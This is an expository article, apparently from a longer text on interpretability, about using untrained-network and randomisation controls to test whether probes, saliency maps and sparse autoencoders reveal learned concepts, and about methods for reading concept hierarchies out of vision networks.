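Hermann and Lampinen showed that a concept can be readable from a network before training begins. Anyone who claims that a network learned a concept therefore needs to repeat the measurement on an untrained control, a network of the same design with random weights.

The control should use the same layer and photographs but a new probe. The two networks arrange their activity differently, so a probe fitted to the trained network would probably fail on the untrained one even if the concept were easy to decode there.

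### Why random weights can score well

A layer with random weights mixes its inputs but can still preserve the information in them. Suppose a picture consists of two numbers, $r$ for redness and $b$ for blueness, and the layer turns them into $2r + b$ and $r - b$. These outputs add up to $3r$, so a linear probe can recover the redness by giving each a weight of 1/3.

The same holds for larger layers. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a random matrix $W$ and has at least as many outputs as inputs, a probe can almost certainly undo the mixing. For any probe $v$ that works on the input, there is a probe $u$ with $W^\top u = v$, and it gives the same answers on the output:

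$$u \cdot Wx = v \cdot x$$

Many layers also turn negative numbers into zero. This loses some information but can make other concepts easier for a probe to detect. Let $p$ and $q$ be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels. If one unit outputs $p - q$ when that is positive, and another outputs $q - p$ when that is positive, their sum is $|p - q|$, which is large wherever the brightness changes sharply. No weighted sum of the pixels can do this. A layer with many random filters will contain rough versions of such pairs, and a probe that adds them up over the whole picture could tell stripes from a plain surface. Only the probe learns, by using the labels to pick out helpful combinations.

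### Correcting for the untrained score

Suppose a probe for "striped" is right about 90% of held-out photographs in a trained network and 82% in an untrained one, where guessing would give 50%. Measured from chance, the trained network has made 80% of the possible gain:

$$\frac{0.90 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.80$$

Measured from the untrained network, it has made 44%:

$$\frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

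The second figure is the corrected score. There are 18 errors per 100 photographs with the untrained network and 10 with the trained one, so training removed 8 of the 18. If the trained network had scored 76%, the corrected score would be −33%, meaning that training had made the concept harder to read.

The correction is sensitive to small samples. With 200 test photographs for each network, the 95% confidence interval for the eight-point gap runs from about 1 to 15 points. Another set of random weights may also give a different score, so it is better to average over several untrained networks. The corrected score becomes unstable when the untrained network already scores close to 100%. If it scores 97% and the trained network scores 98%, the corrected score is 33%, although the difference is one photograph in a hundred. The original scores should therefore always appear next to the corrected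 one.

### What else to randomise

Random weights are one of several possible controls. Each replaces one part of the measurement with something random, and a fall in the score excludes a different explanation:

| What the researcher randomises | Explanation excluded if the score falls |
|---|---|
| The network's weights | The images, the network's design and the probe are enough to produce the score |
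| The labels used to train the network | Training on those images with any labels would produce it |
| The labels used to train the probe | The probe could have memorised any labels equally well |
| The directions in a layer | Any other set of directions would match as many concepts |
| The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Any large dictionary of features would do as well |

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied the first two controls to saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that matter to a network's answer. They randomised the weights of trained classifiers one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed even when no trained weights remained.

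For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks can only memorise the labels, and they do no better than chance on new images. If a method's maps look the same for one of these networks and for a properly trained one, the maps can't be showing what the properly trained network learned about digits or dogs.

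The maps that failed still looked convincing. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Edges often coincide with the object a person expects the network to use.

A failure can also depend on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test with pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then passed, because its maps highlighted the relevant object for a trained network and looked different for one with random weights. When a picture has only one object, a map of its edges may be hard to tell apart from a map of what the network uses. The test remains in use, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

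### Could the probe have memorised the labels?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) randomised the probe's labels instead. They studied ELMo, a language model, with probes that predicted each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

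| Probe and network | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear probe, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear probe, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear probe, untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The first two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the small neural network could memorise nearly any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 and its accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

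The last two rows show why both controls are needed. The untrained layers, which received ELMo's own word vectors as input, came within 0.3 points of the second trained layer. The corrected score for that trained layer, based on accuracy alone, is only 8%. But the random tags were considerably easier to learn from the untrained layers, which suggests that the probe relied more on recognising individual words in those layers. Training apparently changed how the information was encoded, even though accuracy barely changed.

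A visual version could split ImageNet's classes at random into two groups, so that beagles and teapots count as "yes" and poodles and kettles as "no", and then test the probe on new photographs of the same classes. Giving each test photograph its own random label wouldn't work, because no probe could do better than chance. If a probe for "animal" scores 96% and a probe for the random grouping scores 93%, the first probe may have learned a list of classes rather than anything that animals have in common.

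The probe may not be to blame for a high score on random labels, however. An ImageNet classifier has learned to separate those classes, which makes any grouping of them easy to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this problem for language models. Its new type of probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested it was selective. The high figure could come from word identities encoded in the model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that random tags make the task unnaturally simple, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control. Low selectivity is therefore best treated as leaving open whether the probe found the intended property, as it is in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

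A more targeted control shuffles labels only among examples that share a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for language models. Its probes predict whether an internal state taken from one point in a chain of reasoning will help a model answer correctly. Earlier points help more often, so a probe might be detecting only the position. A first control gives all the states at a position the same random label, to test how well a probe can score using position alone. A second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this second control.

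The second control would suit the earlier horse example, where detecting pasture alone gave 90% accuracy. The researcher shuffles the "horse" labels among the pasture photographs, and separately among the rest. A new probe trained on these labels can still score about 90% by detecting pasture, but detecting horses won't improve its score. If the original probe scores 98%, pasture can't account for the last 8 points.

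### Rotating a layer

Network Dissection, which labels single units, needs a different control. When Bau and colleagues rotated a layer, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This rules out the possibility that most directions in the layer match some concept, in which case the units' matches would be nothing special. The number of matches also fell gradually as they rotated the layer further.

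The rotation did not make the layer less useful to the network. Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained the top layers of a scene classifier on rotated and unrotated activity (*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, 2017). Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. They also rotated networks trained on Places365 and on ImageNet ten times each, and the number of matches fell in both.

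This control tests the choice of directions, not the effect of training. The snapshots that Bau and colleagues took during training are more informative about that effect. Detectors for objects and parts began to emerge after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through the training set, so the network's design and the labelled photographs were not enough to produce them.

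### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Fitting an SAE adds another step that can produce a good score by itself. To test for this, a researcher can randomise the network and fit an ordinary SAE to it, or keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE. The main experiments of both kinds used language models.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted separate SAEs to trained and random versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Some random versions had their original starting weights, and others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained weights.

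The researchers scored 100 features from each SAE. For each feature, they had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read passages that activated the feature and describe what the passages had in common. Llama then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the random versions did worse relative to the trained ones.

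Heap and colleagues also tested a network that kept its trained weights but had each word's vector replaced with fresh random noise every time the word appeared. Scores fell to nearly chance. A network with random weights, by contrast, starts from the same vector each time it receives a given word. One feature in a random network responded to "tasks" and another to "small", and features like these are very easy to describe.

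The trained networks did have different features, but the score missed the difference. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words (strictly, over tokens, which can also be parts of words), using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on word $i$. The entropy is 0 if a feature responds to only one word and 2 if its activity is spread evenly over four. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks, but in the random networks it tended to be lower and did not rise. Some features of the largest trained model responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions, which suggests that they represented something more abstract than a word.

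Why random networks preserve such features is partly a matter of algebra. If a layer's input is a sum of a few features, $x = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2$, then multiplying it by any matrix gives

$$Wx = z_1 (W d_1) + z_2 (W d_2)$$

A random network changes the directions of the features in its input but not their strengths, so an SAE may be able to find the same features in the network's output. Heap and colleagues also found in small artificial examples that random networks could make their input look more like a sum of a few features. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

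Other experiments have found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite one in which similar scores distinguished trained single-layer language models from random ones, and another in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in chess-playing networks after training. It's also uncertain how far the Pythia result carries over to pictures, because a word has the same vector each time it appears, while two photographs of dogs may share hardly any pixel values. An SAE on a random vision network would presumably find colours and simple textures more easily than dogs.

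### Random dictionaries on trained networks

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns.
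- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start at random and can move only a limited distance.
- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine what activates each feature are random and fixed, while the activation threshold and the directions learn.

The restricted SAEs scored close to the fully trained ones in the main results. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, which is how accurately a language model can predict a feature's activity from a description. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, which tests how well a single feature predicts a concept, such as the language of a text. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, which tests whether swapping features can make a language model place Paris in Japan without changing what it says about the language spoken in Paris.

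However, these three results do not all come from the same restricted version. The table gives the scores for one type of SAE on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a language model:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

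The frozen decoder nearly matched full training on probing but was far behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did well on editing but less well on probing. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained and restricted SAEs 30 times on each measure, across three layers from two language models. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. So training the whole SAE usually helped, but often not by much. On probing, where guessing gives 0.50, the score rose from 0.692 to 0.721, which gives a corrected score of only 9%.

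The directions in the soft-frozen version are also not entirely random. They must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, so training can turn them by up to 37 degrees. A direction that turns that far can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was originally at right angles to it. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees, the editing score was still 0.68 and the probing score 0.64.

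They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

These results don't show that Gemma failed to learn the concepts, because the network was fully trained in every comparison and a linear probe might have found the concepts easily. A high score from a random dictionary makes the SAE's features weaker evidence, whereas a high score from a random network is a reason to doubt that training produced the concept. Klotz and colleagues' correction for the bird photographs subtracts the score of an SAE with random weights, so it addresses only the first problem.

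Korznikov and colleagues made a smaller comparison with the vision model CLIP. They compared existing SAEs for four of its layers with SAEs of the same design whose weights were entirely random. For rarely active features, they looked at ImageNet pictures that activated each feature to different degrees. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They judged this by eye and calculated no scores, so the comparison isn't enough to establish whether the results for language models also hold for images.

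### What does a failed control refute?

One reply to these results is that an SAE might be describing a random network correctly. Heap and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since a random network preserves or strengthens structure in its input. Adebayo and colleagues mention that convolutional networks with random starting weights, fitted to a single picture, can remove noise from it or fill in missing parts. A network's design evidently builds in some useful assumptions about images.

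This reply is correct that if a probe detects stripes in an untrained network, the network encodes stripes. But the same would then be true of practically every network of that design, whatever its training data, so the finding doesn't show what this particular network learned.

A network can fail this control and still use the concept. The colour detector in the fire-engine example relies entirely on redness, but an untrained network might get the same perfect score for "red" because a probe can read redness from the raw pixels.

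If a probe scores higher on a trained network than on an untrained one, the photographs and the network's design can't fully explain its score, but the comparison doesn't show which concept improved. For example, if training on ImageNet makes pastures easier to detect, the score of a "horse" probe that relies on pasture could rise from 82% to 90% without any change in how the network encodes horses.

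The result also depends on how hard the test is. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared untrained networks with networks trained on ImageNet, none of which had learned to count. In a test of AlexNet, a linear classifier used the network's activity to judge which of two pictures with up to 30 dots had more. It was right 84.5% of the time for the untrained network and 85.4% for the trained one, which gives a corrected score of just 6%. Both networks also had units that responded most to particular numbers of dots.

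The result was different on a harder test, where the pictures had both black and white dots and the classifier had to find the one with the larger proportion of white. In the conflict pairs, that picture had fewer white dots. For example, three white dots and one black are 75% white, while five of each are only 50% white. The untrained network's accuracy was 49.9%, no better than guessing, and the trained network's was 60.6%.

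Cho and colleagues attribute the improvement to a larger angle between the direction in which the activity changed with number and the direction in which it changed with proportion. When two directions are 30 degrees apart, moving the activity one unit along the first also moves it 0.87 units along the second, compared with 0.17 units at 80 degrees. Training increased the angle in all 12 network designs tested, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, and reduced the overlap between the responses to different combinations of number and proportion.

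Training on the same photographs with shuffled labels instead left the two quantities less separate than in the untrained network, so not just any training on those pictures produces the improvement. But correct labels weren't necessary, because networks trained on photographs without labels also separated the quantities. Networks trained without labels on computer-generated patterns did too, so the effect doesn't require anything found only in photographs.

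Scores on the conflict pairs alone can mislead. An AlexNet trained on images of random noise scored 72.5% on these pairs, compared with 60.6% for the network trained on ImageNet. On pairs where the picture with the larger proportion of white also had more white dots, the noise-trained network scored only 52.3%, compared with 78.9% for the ImageNet-trained network. A classifier that always chose the picture with fewer white dots would get all the conflict pairs right and all the other pairs wrong.

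## How is a concept hierarchy read out of a network?

A claim about a concept hierarchy covers the relations between concepts as well as the concepts themselves. The claim that a network places "dog" under "animal" could mean that the network confuses dogs with cats more often than with lorries, that a feature for animals is active whenever a feature for dogs is, or that the network learned to tell animals from man-made objects before it learned to tell dogs from cats. Any one of these can be true of a network without the others being true.

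### Four kinds of hierarchy

| Kind | Example | How researchers look for it |
|---|---|---|
| General to specific categories | Animal, dog, beagle | Cluster the classifier's mistakes or its activity, or link SAE features |
| Wholes and parts | Car, wheel | Link features that are active in the same place |
| Simple to complex features | Colours, then textures, then objects | Name the units in each layer |
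| Early to late learning | Animals against artefacts, then beagles against poodles | Test broad and narrow categories throughout training |

Every beagle is a dog, so a feature for the category "dog" should be active whenever a feature for "beagle" is. Parts don't follow this rule, because a wheel may belong to a bicycle instead of a car, and a photograph of a car may hide its wheels. The last two rows of the table describe an order rather than a tree. Finding that early layers respond to colours and late layers to dogs doesn't show that the network uses the colours to recognise the dogs.

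### Clustering a classifier's mistakes

The simplest method uses only the classifier's predictions. A confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell counts the images with that combination. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) reordered the matrices of several ImageNet classifiers so that classes often confused with each other were close together. Two blocks appeared, one for natural objects and one for artefacts, and they contained more than 98% of the mistakes. If the mistakes were random, two blocks of equal size would contain about half of them. Each block had smaller blocks inside it.

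Kang and Lin (2021), in *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers*, turn such a matrix into a tree automatically:

1. For each pair of classes, average the two error rates (the share of cats labelled "dog" and the share of dogs labelled "cat"). This is the pair's similarity.
2. Set a tolerance, which is a chosen number $r$ times the highest similarity in the matrix.
3. Merge two classes if their similarity is above zero and within the tolerance of the highest similarity that either has with any other class.
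4. Calculate the similarity between the new groups by averaging over their members, and repeat.
5. When nothing more can merge, put whatever is left under a single root.

Suppose a classifier labels 12% of cats as dogs and 8% of dogs as cats, which gives a similarity of 0.10. Let the similarity be 0.03 for dog and horse, 0.01 for cat and horse, 0.06 for car and lorry, and zero for all other pairs. With $r = 0.1$, the tolerance is 0.01. In the first round, cats merge with dogs and cars with lorries, but horses stay separate because their similarity to dogs, 0.03, is far below the 0.10 between dogs and cats. In the next round, horses have an average similarity of 0.02 with the cat–dog group and join it. The classifier never confuses animals with vehicles, so those two groups merge only at the root.

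With $r = 1$, the tolerance is 0.10, and cats, dogs and horses all merge in one step, so the tree has no cat–dog group. With $r = 0.8$, dogs can merge with cats and with horses, but cats and horses can't merge with each other. The analyst must then decide whether a class may have two parents. If not, dogs join only the cats. All these trees are built from the same classifier mistakes.

Kang and Lin tested two networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and built a tree of classes from each network's mistakes. For eight of the classes, both trees had the same structure as the one in WordNet. The tree for the network with 93.64% accuracy grouped frogs with birds, while the tree for the network with 97.61% accuracy separated them. But the more accurate network made only about 240 mistakes on the 10,000 test pictures, spread over 45 pairs of classes, so a few pictures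 could change its tree. This method would produce no hierarchy for a classifier that made no mistakes, however the classifier organised its activity.

A network can also confuse classes for reasons unrelated to category. Alsallakh and colleagues found units that responded to both vehicles and mammals because of a shared pose. Other units separated groups partly by background. No unit responded much more to the "devices" group than to other classes, so a category in the tree need not have its own unit.

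### Clustering the network's activity

A network's activity can reveal relations between classes even if the network never confuses them. One simple approach is to average a layer's activity for each class, then repeatedly join the two closest groups. Kang and Lin mention a variant that represents each class by its weights in the last layer.

The hierarchy depends on how the analyst measures the distance between groups. Suppose the averages for dog, wolf, cat and lion lie along a line at 0, 2, 5 and 8.5. Dog and wolf join first. If the distance between two groups is the distance between their nearest members, cat is 3 from the dog–wolf group and 3.5 from lion, so it joins dog and wolf. If it is the average distance between their members, cat is 4 from the dog–wolf group, so it joins lion instead.

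Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, used a more elaborate method that doesn't need class labels. They treated a layer's activity as a landscape, with hills where many images lie close together:

1. Estimate the density around each image from its $k$ nearest neighbours.
2. Mark an image as a peak if it has a higher density than all its neighbours and is not among the neighbours of any denser image.
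3. Assign every other image to the same hill as its nearest neighbour of higher density.
4. Find the pass between each pair of adjoining hills, which is the densest point on their border.
5. Merge two hills if one peak is barely higher than the pass.
6. Join the remaining hills into a tree, starting with those that have the highest passes between them.

Two hills merge in step 5 if

$$\log \frac{\text{density at the peak}}{\text{density at the pass}} < 2Z\sqrt{\frac{4k+2}{k(k+1)}}$$

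where $Z$ is the level of confidence that the analyst requires. With $k = 30$ and $Z = 1$, a peak must be about 2.1 times as dense as the pass to remain separate. With $Z = 2$, it must be 4.3 times as dense, so the tree will have fewer branches.

In the last layer of ResNet152, a 152-layer network, the animal part of the tree first split into mammals and other animals. Lower branches contained dogs, birds, reptiles and insects, and higher passes joined similar dog breeds. Nobody had given the network these groupings, although similar animals also look alike in photographs.

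Doimo and colleagues also tracked the density of image representations through the layers, using 300 photographs from each of 300 ImageNet classes. At the input, two density peaks roughly separated light pictures from dark ones, but these had disappeared by layer 34. By layer 97, there were two new peaks, one with more animals and the other with more artefacts. These still contained 97% of the images at layer 142, then split into groups such as dogs, spiders and four-wheeled vehicles, and finally into single classes.

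The hills separated animals from artefacts only weakly. Their match with the two categories scored 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the hills and categories were of equal size, that score would mean about 73% of the images were on the expected hill.

To track single classes, Doimo and colleagues measured the share of each photograph's 30 nearest neighbours that belonged to its own class. The average rose from 10% in layer 142 to 72% by the last layers. They compare this sudden change to nucleation, the start of crystal formation in a liquid. However, the photographs came from the network's training set, so some of the grouping by class in the last layers may reflect memorised labels. The suddenness also depends on the measure. With 300 neighbours, the jump is much less clear, and another common measure of similarity between layers rises steadily from the early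 layers on.

### From colours to objects

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) tested whether layers progress from simple to complex features by naming the units in four vision transformers. The researchers used CLIP-Dissect, which shows a network many pictures and gives each unit the word that best fits its most activating pictures, according to CLIP. They used 113,305 pictures and a vocabulary of 20,000 common English words. They kept a name only if its match score was above the average for that layer, then sorted the names into categories such as colours and objects.

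Colours were the largest category in the first layer, where one network had 19 units named "green". Names of textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and names of objects, animals and plants in the late ones. A ResNet50 showed much the same progression. Early units in a convolutional network see only a small patch of the picture, which may force them to respond to simple things. A vision transformer can combine information from the whole picture in its first layer, so its design doesn't force this order.

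The number of different names in a layer also roughly doubled from early to later layers, starting at fewer than 100. But the names in use included only 45 colours, compared with 449 objects and machines, so layers that respond mostly to colours had fewer names available. The cutoff also kept about 310 to 330 of the 768 units in every layer, which hides any difference in how many units people could name. Dorszewski and colleagues don't report results for untrained networks. Random weights preserve colour well, so some of the colour names in early layers might appear without training.

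This method orders categories but does not link concepts to each other. It can show that "green" tends to appear before "elephant", but not that the network places "elephant" under "animal".

### Broad categories before narrow ones

A network can learn categories in a different order from the one in which they appear across its layers. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, tracked how ImageNet classifiers learn broad and narrow categories. (A hypernym is a word for a broader category, as "dog" is for "beagle".) The researchers trained the networks on the usual 1,000 classes, then sorted the networks' answers into three groups: 522 classes of artefacts, 398 of animals and 80 others. If a network labels a beagle as a poodle, the class is wrong, but the answer still counts as correct at the group level because both are animals.

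A network is more likely to get a broad group right by luck than a narrow one, so Malashin and colleagues made three random groups of the same sizes as the real ones. A ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy after 6 epochs for the real groups and after 64 for the random ones. Group size therefore can't explain why the network learned the real groups so quickly.

Its final accuracy was 79% for single classes, 87.6% for the random groups and 97.7% for the real ones. If wrong answers were random classes, about 44% would fall in the right group ($0.522^2 + 0.398^2 + 0.080^2$), giving a group accuracy of about 88%. With the real groups, about 89% of the wrong answers fell in the right group.

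That is less than the 98% of mistakes that fell within Alsallakh and colleagues' two blocks. They found these blocks by sorting the mistakes, which favours blocks that contain many of them, while Malashin and colleagues took their groups from WordNet. The two studies also used different networks and different numbers of groups.

Malashin and colleagues found the same tendency in three other network designs, on a second image collection and in a language model that classified texts. Alsallakh and colleagues had seen something similar in AlexNet, where the main blocks were visible after one epoch. They also reported that AlexNet's early layers could separate broad groups almost as well as its output. When Malashin and colleagues tested this with linear probes on a ResNet-50, no intermediate layer separated the groups as well as the deeper layers did, even though the network learned broad categories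 early in training. AlexNet is much shallower, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Comparing a network with a human hierarchy

Researchers can also compare a network's activity with WordNet. Malashin and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of classes in a layer and counted the steps between the same classes in WordNet. The correlation between the two rose quickly in the first five epochs, reached 0.6 in the top layers midway through training, and then declined. They link the decline to neural collapse, in which a network classifies all its training images correctly and its classes become equally far apart. A tree built from these distances would then contain almost no information about how the classes are related. A network trained for longer can therefore appear less hierarchical, even if it is more accurate.

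*Abstraction Alignment* (2024) also compares the relations a model has learned with those that people recognise. It represents human knowledge as a graph whose edges run from specific concepts to general ones. An edge can stand for a relation such as "type of" or "located in" (Montreal is located in Quebec).

One way to use such a graph is to add up a classifier's probabilities at each level. Suppose it gives a picture probabilities of 0.40 for beagle, 0.35 for poodle, 0.20 for tabby cat and 0.05 for lorry. These add up to 0.75 for dog and 0.95 for animal, so most of the classifier's uncertainty is about the kind of animal. If it had divided the same probabilities between beagle and several vehicles, its uncertainty would fit the human graph much less well. This method tests how closely a network's answers fit a given hierarchy, but it can't discover a different one.

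### Linking features that are active together

SAE features can produce a hierarchy that nobody specified in advance. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, divided each picture into 196 patches and trained a Matryoshka SAE with 8,192 features on CLIP's activity for each patch. This kind of SAE learns to reconstruct the activity from a small set of features alone, from a larger set that includes the small one, and so on. This encourages the smallest set to represent general concepts.

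Wittenmayer and colleagues then calculated how often feature $i$ was active given that feature $j$ was, counting each patch in proportion to the strength of $j$:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\text{total strength of } j \text{ in patches where both are active}}{\text{total strength of } j \text{ in all patches}}$$

If $C_{ij}$ is at least 0.75, feature $i$ becomes a parent of feature $j$. Suppose the feature for "leatherback turtle" is active in three patches with strengths 5, 3 and 2, and the feature for "turtle" is active in the first two. The score is $(5 + 3)/10 = 0.8$, so "turtle" becomes a parent of "leatherback turtle". Without weighting by strength, the score would be 2/3 and there would be no link. If "turtle" is equally strong in 20 patches, including those two, the score in the other direction is only 0.1.

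Using patches instead of whole pictures reduces accidental links. A feature for fields might be active in most pictures of cows, but not in the patches that show a cow's head. But the method doesn't distinguish kinds from parts. Wittenmayer and colleagues count both "leatherback turtle" and "turtle shell" as possible children of "turtle".

In a survey, one of two evaluations of the links, people rated most of the 990 linked pairs of features as mostly or fully related. The survey also included 110 random pairs, but the researchers excluded participants who gave any of these a high rating, so the random pairs are not an independent comparison.

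The other evaluation tested the direction of the links. GPT-5.5, a language model that accepts images, was given example pictures for 1,000 linked pairs of features. It rated both features as coherent in 727 pairs and identified a clear parent and child in 376 of these. Its choice of parent matched the graph in 300 of the 376, or 80%, well above the 50% expected by chance. However, it found no clear direction in nearly half the coherent pairs.

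The names in the graph can make its links look more convincing than they are. Later features in a Matryoshka SAE represent what the earlier ones leave out, so they can be hard to name on their own. A feature for baked potatoes was first named "Inspiron", a brand of computer. Wittenmayer and colleagues therefore add the parents' directions to a feature's own before choosing its name, which corrected this one to "Baked Potato". But if a link is wrong, the false parent will also influence the name. The survey and the GPT-5.5 test avoided this problem by showing pictures.

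### What should a hierarchy of features satisfy?

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out seven requirements for a hierarchy from general to specific concepts:

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | A person can understand what each feature represents |
| Hierarchical abstractness | A child is more specific than its parent |
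| Sibling similarity | Children of the same parent are related to one another |
| Activation implication | If a child is active, so is its parent |
| Activation dominance | The parent is usually at least as strong as the child |
| Frequent refinement | If a parent is active, at least one child often is too |
| Conditional correlation | The parent tends to be stronger when its children are stronger |

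The first three concern the meaning of the features. The others concern their activity in individual pictures, and three of these have simple formulas. For a parent $p$ and a child $c$ with strengths $a_p$ and $a_c$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{implication} &= P(p \text{ active} \mid c \text{ active}) \\
\text{dominance} &= P(a_p \ge a_c \mid p \text{ and } c \text{ active}) \\
\text{refinement} &= P(\text{at least one child active} \mid p \text{ active})
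\end{aligned}$$

Suppose an SAE has a feature for dogs with two children, and their strengths in seven pictures of dogs are as follows:

| Picture | Dog | Beagle | Poodle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The beagle feature is active in four pictures and the dog feature in three of them, so implication is 0.75. The dog feature is at least as strong as the beagle feature in two of those three, so dominance is 0.67. The dog feature is active in six pictures in all, and four of them also have an active child feature, so refinement is 0.67.

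Grandien and colleagues compute conditional correlation by comparing the ranks of the parent feature's strength and the strongest child feature's strength, using only pictures in which a child feature is active. Here the correlation is −0.7, because the dog feature weakens as the beagle feature gets stronger. The dog feature is inactive in picture 4, although it shows a beagle.

That last case is known as feature absorption, and it follows from how SAEs are trained. An SAE has to reconstruct activity with few active features. It could represent a beagle with two features, as $d_{\text{dog}} + d_{\text{beagle}}$, but it could also learn a single feature whose direction is that sum, which gives the same reconstruction with one fewer active feature. The beagle feature has then absorbed the dog feature. Someone who looked only at the dog feature might conclude that the network doesn't represent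 beagles as dogs, even if a linear probe for "dog" classified every beagle correctly.

Grandien and colleagues call this the hard form of absorption and also describe a soft form, as in pictures 1 to 3, where the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. A child that is stronger than its parent isn't always a fault. For a picture of an egg, a network may have higher confidence that the picture shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken. The researchers therefore judge dominance over the whole dataset instead of requiring it in every picture.

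### Six autoencoders on the same networks

Grandien and colleagues applied these requirements to six types of SAE, each trained on activity from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that accepts images. For five types, they built the graph with Wittenmayer and colleagues' method but used a threshold of 0.9. The sixth, H-SAE, has a built-in hierarchy of 361 parents with 16 children each.

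The table shows the graphs for CLIP, averaged over three training runs. Each SAE had about 6,140 features. "Depth" is the number of levels in the deepest branch.

| SAE type | How it differs | Features in graph | Depth | Features at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps only the 64 strongest features | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | Separate groups of features with different penalties | 974 | 2.7 | 3 |
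| ArchMSAE | Matryoshka, with nested sets of features | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 |
| ActMSAE | Matryoshka, with different numbers of active features | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| MP-SAE | Chooses features one at a time to explain what is left | 0 | – | – |
| H-SAE | Built-in parents and children | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 |

Most of the graphs had essentially two levels, with only a few deeper features. The other two networks showed a broadly similar pattern. Since all six SAEs described the same CLIP activity, the differences in the table must come from the SAEs and the way the graphs were built. MP-SAE's graph for CLIP was empty, yet it reconstructed the activity best, leaving 6% of the variation unexplained compared with 11–14% for the others. An empty graph is therefore poor evidence that a network has no hierarchy.

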